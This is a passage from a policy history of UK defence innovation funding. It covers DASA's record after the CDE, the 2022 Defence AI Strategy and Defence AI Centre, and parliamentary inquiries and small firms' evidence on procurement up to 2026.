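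Some of DASA's smaller autonomy projects came closer to military users. Glic, a start-up in rural Aberdeenshire, had designed a hitch that connects a vehicle to a trailer without human help. DASA awarded it £99,000 in 2019 to adapt the design for NATO vehicles, and the British Army paid for further work. In a trial, the hitch connected a trailer to a military Land Rover, which towed it safely over uneven ground. By 2022 Glic had raised more money to develop a version for larger vehicles, but DASA had reported no order. The Department for International Development contributed money to another DASA competition, on autonomous delivery of supplies to front-line troops, and saw a humanitarian use for the same technology.

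### The case for a willing buyer

The Defence Innovation External Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts that Fallon had promised to appoint, made its first report in April 2018. The panel first met in July 2017, after the CDE had closed, and assessed innovation across the whole ministry. Its criticisms are therefore not a judgement of the CDE, although some would have been familiar to firms the CDE had funded.

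The panel found that the ministry often pursued projects when nobody had identified how they would be brought into use. It also thought that approving some small innovation projects might cost more than the contracts were worth, partly because commercial officers held them to the same standards as major programmes. It gave no figures for this. The panel suggested a lighter process for projects below perhaps £100,000, a limit that would have covered most CDE contracts.

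Its most drastic advice was to fund an innovation project only if a front-line command or other user was willing to buy a successful result. This would have forced researchers and users to talk before any money was spent, and might have spared small firms from developing products without a customer.

But it would probably also have stopped Many Drones Make Light Work at the start. The CDE ran that competition as part of a Dstl research programme, and the RAF had no swarm squadron until 2020. In 2016 a commander could hardly have promised to buy a swarm without knowing what it would cost or how many people would be needed to control it. Phase 1 contracts of £40,000 to £80,000 were a cheap way to start finding out. A strict buyer test also favours improvements to equipment that users already understand, and makes it harder to fund the unexpected proposals that Byrne had hoped might change a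 requirement.

The panel asked for more staff and money for DASA so that it could take more risks, and proposed cancelling the weakest tenth of research projects each year. Its test would also have allowed projects to fail, since the user had to be willing to buy only if the work succeeded. However, a command gives up little by making such a promise, and a later budget cut could easily undo it.

The advice makes more sense for later, larger contracts. By November 2018 Dstl had nearly two years of swarm research to draw on, and DASA was about to commit £2.5 million. Yet DASA still told bidders only that they "may also wish to include" the intended military users, where known. That left suppliers to find a customer inside an organisation they knew far less well than DASA did. The third phase of the Innovation Challenge was stricter, requiring private money and a willing part of the ministry.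 Requiring a buyer only at that stage would protect early research and still prevent the most expensive dead ends. Such a rule has not been shown to lead to more purchases, because the challenge's winners had secured development money rather than orders.

### DASA's record

DASA soon spent far more than the CDE had. It committed £19.2 million to 155 projects in 2017–18 and £36.8 million to 226 the next year. Mönch's trade press report *245 Projects Funded, 55% with SMEs* (2020) gives £42.8 million for 245 projects in 2019–20. DASA (2022) reports that by the end of March 2022 it had agreed to fund 1,065 projects and awarded over £180 million. The CDE had placed almost the same number of contracts in eight years, so DASA reached that total faster and spent much more on each project.

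Small firms also did better. In 2018–19 SMEs submitted 57 per cent of DASA's proposals, the same share as at the CDE, but won 53 per cent of the funded projects, compared with 43 per cent of the CDE's contracts. The comparison is rough, since some of the projects DASA funded that year may have come from earlier bids, but the gap between SMEs' share of proposals and their share of awards seems to have been much smaller than at the CDE.

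DASA was much less precise about uptake. In 2018 it promised to develop an evaluation framework and measures for everything it did. Four years later its head, Anita Friend, wrote that "numerous" proofs of concept were in the hands of users, but gave no number. In the same review, DASA acknowledged that it had at first concentrated on finding and funding ideas. In its 2021 strategy it aimed to get more of them into use, and it added loans, business mentoring and a fund to help suppliers find their first customer.

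The nearest thing to an outside evaluation is DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator Growth Impact Report 2025* (2025), for which the data company Beauhurst traced what happened to 461 SMEs after DASA funded them. Of these, 107 had raised a total of £592 million from investors by the end of 2024, including £109 million raised by the medical testing firm Osler Diagnostics. The SMEs had added 1,842 jobs by 2023. Beauhurst had no comparison group of similar firms without DASA funding, so it could not tell how much of this growth DASA had caused.

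Beauhurst was measuring business growth, which can happen without any sale to the armed forces. It singled out the £18 million sale of Blue Bear in August 2023. That sale came two and a half years after Dstl announced the results of a swarm trial that had led to no known military order.

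## The Defence AI Strategy, the Defence AI Centre and the changes since 2022

The Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) on 15 June 2022, five and a half years after the CDE closed. Its main text does not mention the CDE. The CDEI, which it does mention, was the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an unrelated government body. The same day, the ministry published a policy on "ambitious, safe and responsible" use of AI, including ethical principles that it had written with the CDEI, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022).

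### What the ministry promised small suppliers

The ministry planned to adopt mature products, which it called "AI Now", in areas from logistics to personnel management. Local teams would choose and buy them. The central science programme would lead "AI Next", the research on new military capabilities.

The ministry admitted, much as it had in 2007, that "structural and procedural obstacles" could keep out new suppliers, especially small ones. Most of its remedies had no dates or funding figures. It was testing faster ways to buy technology, and it would "explore opportunities" to simplify small digital purchases so that suppliers could move more easily from a proof of concept to a sale. Most CDE projects had stopped at about the proof-of-concept stage. The ministry did not define a small purchase, although its advisory panel had suggested a threshold in 2018.

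The plans for experiments were more specific. Teams would start with fairly simple projects, put early versions in front of users and accept that some work would lead nowhere. Users, engineers and buyers would work together throughout. The ministry also wanted its AI research programmes to plan how to buy the results and handle the intellectual property. This improved on the CDE's early years, but the ministry did not require a buyer to commit to anything.

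The ministry also promised to open up its datasets to developers wherever possible, and to look into sharing synthetic ones where the real data was too sensitive. Bidders in the CDE's 2015 autonomy competition had to find their own data. Firms would also get far more access to the ministry's specialist computers and test facilities. A small AI company might well value this access more than a £60,000 contract, since it could not get military data anywhere else.

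DASA's role was modest and mostly unchanged. It would keep issuing themed calls and using its regional innovation partners to help AI firms start working in defence, and the ministry would consider expanding DASA's mentoring and finance service. DASA's calls can be traced to the CDE, because DASA had taken over the CDE's live projects and, at first, its web portal. The other promises to small firms share only the CDE's aims, and officials had been making similar promises since before the CDE opened.

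The CDE had only bought research, but the ministry now planned to work with the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which could take shares in companies whose AI had both civil and military uses.

### The Defence AI Centre

The prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced the Defence AI Centre (DAIC) in November 2020, and it began initial operations in April 2022. It is part of the Digital Foundry, a network of software teams led by Defence Digital, the Ministry of Defence's IT organisation. It draws its expertise from Defence Digital, Dstl and the ministry's equipment-buying arm. The Defence AI Strategy gives no budget or staff number for the centre.

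The DAIC mainly serves customers inside the ministry, whereas the CDE worked mainly with outside inventors. The DAIC promotes AI across the armed forces, helps to develop projects and expand the successful ones, and provides shared tools, data services and advice so that each team does not have to build its own. It also writes technical standards and handbooks.

The CDE and the DAIC overlap in a few places. Dstl hosted the CDE and contributes expertise to the DAIC, but there is no sign that CDE staff, contracts or procedures passed to the new centre. The DAIC has held an event to teach small firms how to work with defence, as the CDE often did, though any office that needs new suppliers would probably have a similar aim.

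The DAIC does not control AI across the ministry. A separate policy unit, the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, sets the rules on matters such as ethics and acceptable risk. The army, navy and air force own most of their projects, and the strategy ruled out any "single overall owner" for AI.

By 2022 the ministry had more than 200 research and development programmes related to AI. It described several in the strategy, at very different stages:

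| Project | Purpose | Stage by June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software on Exercise Spring Storm | Analyse terrain and other data to speed up army planning | Trialled by soldiers in May 2021 |
| SPOTTER | Find objects in classified satellite images | Trained and able to monitor sites automatically, with more object types planned |
| SAPIENT | Let sensors from different makers work together and make simple decisions | Demonstrated with live sensors and targets |
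| Project Wilton | Hunt sea mines with three autonomous boats | In trials, under a £25 million agreement with industry |

Wilton was the closest of the four to an ordinary purchase. The ministry did not link any of them to the CDE. Another project, ATLAS, is the nearest match to the CDE's own work. It was an unmanned ground vehicle that used cameras and other sensors to navigate without GPS. The CDE had set almost the same problem in 2015 and paid Oxbotica and Horiba Mira to work on it. But the ministry named no supplier for ATLAS in the strategy, so the similarity is not evidence that ATLAS grew out of the CDE's work.

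### "A lot of aspiration but not a lot of detail"

Five weeks after the strategy appeared, two researchers discussed it with the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee, which published their evidence as *Defence concepts and capabilities* (2022). One of them, Kenneth Payne of King's College London, found "a lot of aspiration but not a lot of detail" in the ministry's recent plans, including the strategy. He asked how the ministry would get from 20 drones flying together in a small Dstl project, presumably the swarm that the CDE's competition had led to, to equipment used on a large scale. He had found no definite answer in the strategy.

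Payne also described a recent advertisement for an ethics post at the DAIC with a salary of £40,000. He thought the post might be the centre's most important job. He said few people could credibly apply for it and the technology industry paid far more.

Simona Soare of the International Institute for Strategic Studies was somewhat kinder. She thought Britain was potentially better placed than other European countries to turn private technology to military use, and she welcomed the strategy's attention to skills and trust. But she found no clear measures of progress in it. She expected early results mostly in back-office work, logistics and maintenance rather than on the battlefield.

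Soare credited DASA and Dstl with trying to shorten their application forms and award times. She said American awards took weeks and needed forms of only five to seven pages, which mattered to a start-up with five employees. She gave no British figures, but the CDE's target for decisions and DASA's reported time to contract were also in weeks, so the gap may have been narrower than she suggested for small research awards.

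Her point about where to put an innovation office is harder to answer. She told the peers that governments tend to set up such bodies outside their defence ministries to escape bureaucracy, but then struggle to bring the results back in, which she thought deepened the valley of death. She was discussing ARIA, the government's new research agency, and defence innovation in general, but the CDE had much the same problem even though it was formally inside the ministry. Soare's counter-example was DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which works at a distance from the rest of the department but has direct access to senior officials who can move a project on.

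### The Commons inquiry

MPs took evidence on defence AI in February and March 2024, but a general election interrupted their work. A new committee finished it, and the Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) came out on 10 January 2025. It concluded that the ministry had a "say-do gap", speaking of AI as a technology that would transform warfare but treating it as "a novelty or a niche interest". Contributors broadly agreed with the strategy's priorities but complained that hardly any AI projects had got beyond small experiments.

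Much of this evidence came from companies such as Palantir and Anduril, which stood to gain if the ministry bought more AI, but some of the failures were easy to check. The ministry had told every major part of defence to respond to the strategy within six months. Two and a half years later, only the army had published its own full AI strategy. The ministry also missed its target of providing cloud computing for secret data by the end of 2022. A senior official said that a version on the ministry's own premises had been running since early 2023, but did not explain how it would help AI developers. Soare told the MPs that an implementation plan existed but was not public.

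The DAIC received mixed reviews. The trade body techUK thought it communicated its priorities clearly, and Palantir's Phil Morris said it had made "significant strides". But techUK did not know whether the centre could tell the army, navy and air force what to do, or how it related to their own AI teams. Its head was a one-star officer, the equivalent of a brigadier, which the Defence Committee took as a sign of limited influence. When the MPs asked where the DAIC was based, witnesses were unsure whether it had premises. The committee recommended giving it a site where people from industry, universities and the forces could work together. The ministry had opened Harwell in 2008 with a similar idea, although the MPs did not cite it.

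The committee also wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, to lead the forces' transformation, including the adoption of AI. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, had argued for something similar. He feared that a separate senior official for AI would produce "a lot of conferences" without getting much to work.

The committee heard that DASA's "pull-through", the movement of funded ideas into larger use, was weak. Mikolaj Firlej of the University of Surrey and the investment firm Air Street Capital said in their submissions that very few small defence technology companies had reached a larger commercial scale after receiving DASA money. The committee gave no count to support this. DASA's later growth study did not settle the point because it did not measure sales to the armed forces.

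Frazer-Nash Consultancy, which had designed the CDE-funded exercise bike, submitted evidence to this inquiry jointly with the engineering company KBR. They warned that companies might not invest if the ministry could not say what it wanted to use AI for. Frazer-Nash was still working in defence a decade after its CDE project, but its involvement in the inquiry does not show that the CDE had anything to do with its interest in AI.

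In February 2024 the DAIC had tried to meet that complaint with a *Defence AI Playbook*, which set out six areas where AI might help. The MPs thought it too vague to guide an investor. They also criticised the ministry's habit of specifying a solution in detail before asking for bids. Keith Dear, another contributor, suggested contracting for a result and letting firms decide how to achieve it. The CDE had come fairly close to this in its themed competitions, though it was buying research, where failure costs much less.

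The committee's most practical recommendation was a fund, inside the existing procurement budget, to expand successful prototypes into equipment the forces could use. Neither the CDE nor DASA had enough money for that. Even with such a fund, someone in the forces would still have to want the product and pay to run it for years.

### New money and a new taskforce

The government replied on 4 April 2025, in the Defence Committee's *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025). The 2025 Strategic Defence Review called for a new partnership between government and the defence industry. That September, ministers listed commitments including £400 million for defence innovation, £2.5 billion of extra spending with SMEs by 2028 and a new National Armaments Director, according to a summary of their letter in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretaries of State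 for Business and Trade* (2025). The £400 million is far more than the CDE awarded in total, even allowing for inflation.

By 2026 UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), a newer ministry body, was running competitions, as the CDE and DASA had done. This similarity alone does not show that UKDI inherited anything from the CDE. Any inheritance would have had to come through DASA's staff, contracts or procedures.

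On 10 June 2026 the defence secretary, John Healey, and the ministry's most senior officials wrote to everyone in defence. Their letter, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to get AI to the front line. The taskforce would work on combining intelligence from many sources, understanding radio and radar signals despite enemy jamming, and automating military planning, and on swarms of uncrewed vehicles. The swarm work is close to what the CDE asked for in 2016, but the letter named no supplier or earlier project, so it does not link the taskforce to the swarm flown at Spadeadam.

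The letter also promised a "new Defence Strategic Approach to AI", with detailed action plans from each part of defence. The ministry had asked for much the same in 2022, when it also said it would refresh the strategy after two years. Its leaders now wanted a clear route for turning successful local experiments into defence-wide tools, and a way of buying AI with fewer obstacles for small British firms. The Commons committee had asked for both kinds of change 17 months earlier. The Chief of the Defence Staff co-signed the letter, but it did not give him the lead role the committee had recommended. It also did not mention the DAIC or UKDI, so their part in the new plans was unclear.

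### What small firms told the Lords in 2026

Two weeks later, the heads of three small defence companies gave evidence to peers: Graham Booth of 2iC, which makes software, and Jon Parker of Flyby Technology and Tom Redman of Evolve Dynamics, which make drones. The Industry and Regulators Committee's *The relationship between the Government and the defence industry* (2026) is a transcript of the session that neither the witnesses nor the members had yet been able to correct. All three witnesses wanted the ministry to spend more with firms like theirs. They were already established suppliers, so failure to become suppliers cannot explain their complaints.

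Booth doubted that the ministry would reach its £2.5 billion target. Its direct spending with SMEs had fallen in each of the last three years of published figures, and nobody had set aside money for the increase. He estimated that there were about 5,000 SMEs in defence, which would mean an extra £500,000 for each. The ministry had aimed for about a decade to place 25 per cent of its spending with SMEs, but Booth said it had never done so. It once thought it had, then discovered that it had counted some spending twice. Booth, who had chaired a ministry working group on SME data, had seen universities and subsidiaries of multinationals listed as SMEs. If the lists are still that inaccurate, the ministry could think it had met its new target without having helped any small firms.

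Booth's harshest criticism was of the Office for Small Business Growth, which the ministry had set up to help such firms. He had contributed to the office's early work, but said it had "zero chance of success" in its current form. It had four staff and could not spend money or place contracts. The CDE had also been small, but it had a budget and could sign contracts. Booth wanted the new office to have the same power, perhaps by using Commercial X, a ministry contracting team with a reputation for speed.

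Redman's company had won four ministry contracts over the previous year, each worth more than £500,000. One took 12 to 18 months to agree, although the forces wanted the drones and had the money. Commercial X agreed a contract of similar size in three to four months, which Redman put down to its smaller team and greater willingness to move quickly. This is one company's experience, but Palantir and the British firm Faculty AI had also praised Commercial X to the Commons committee.

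Even after a firm has crossed the valley of death, its orders can evidently leave it short of cash. The ministry usually paid most of the price on delivery, so Redman's company had to buy parts for four orders at once with its own money. Banks disliked the company's dependence on a single customer, and it could borrow no more than £100,000 against its invoices. Its investors covered the rest. Without them, Redman said, the company might have had to turn down some of the work.

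The witnesses also found it hard to know where to apply. Booth's colleagues had counted well over 100 framework agreements, the approved lists of suppliers through which the ministry places much of its work. Buyers tended to use whichever list they knew. The army once moved work that 2iC was already doing to a list the company was not on, so 2iC had to continue as a subcontractor. Parker described a tender meant for newcomers that gave marks for previous government programmes. He wanted a single portal for every opportunity, which the CDE's website had come close to providing for early research.

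Booth said, without giving a source, that DASA had "proudly claimed" to reject 90 per cent of good bids. If the figure is right, DASA rejected a larger share of good proposals than the CDE had rejected of all proposals. Booth thought the ministry should fund any credible idea and find out later which ones worked.

That would help more firms get started. But unless the total budget grew, it would also leave less money for each firm and worsen the shortage of follow-on contracts that the CDE's firms had faced. Redman's proposals address that shortage better. He wanted the ministry to choose several winners from a competition rather than one, sign contracts lasting several years, and place follow-on orders within weeks once a product had proved itself in a trial or in Ukraine.
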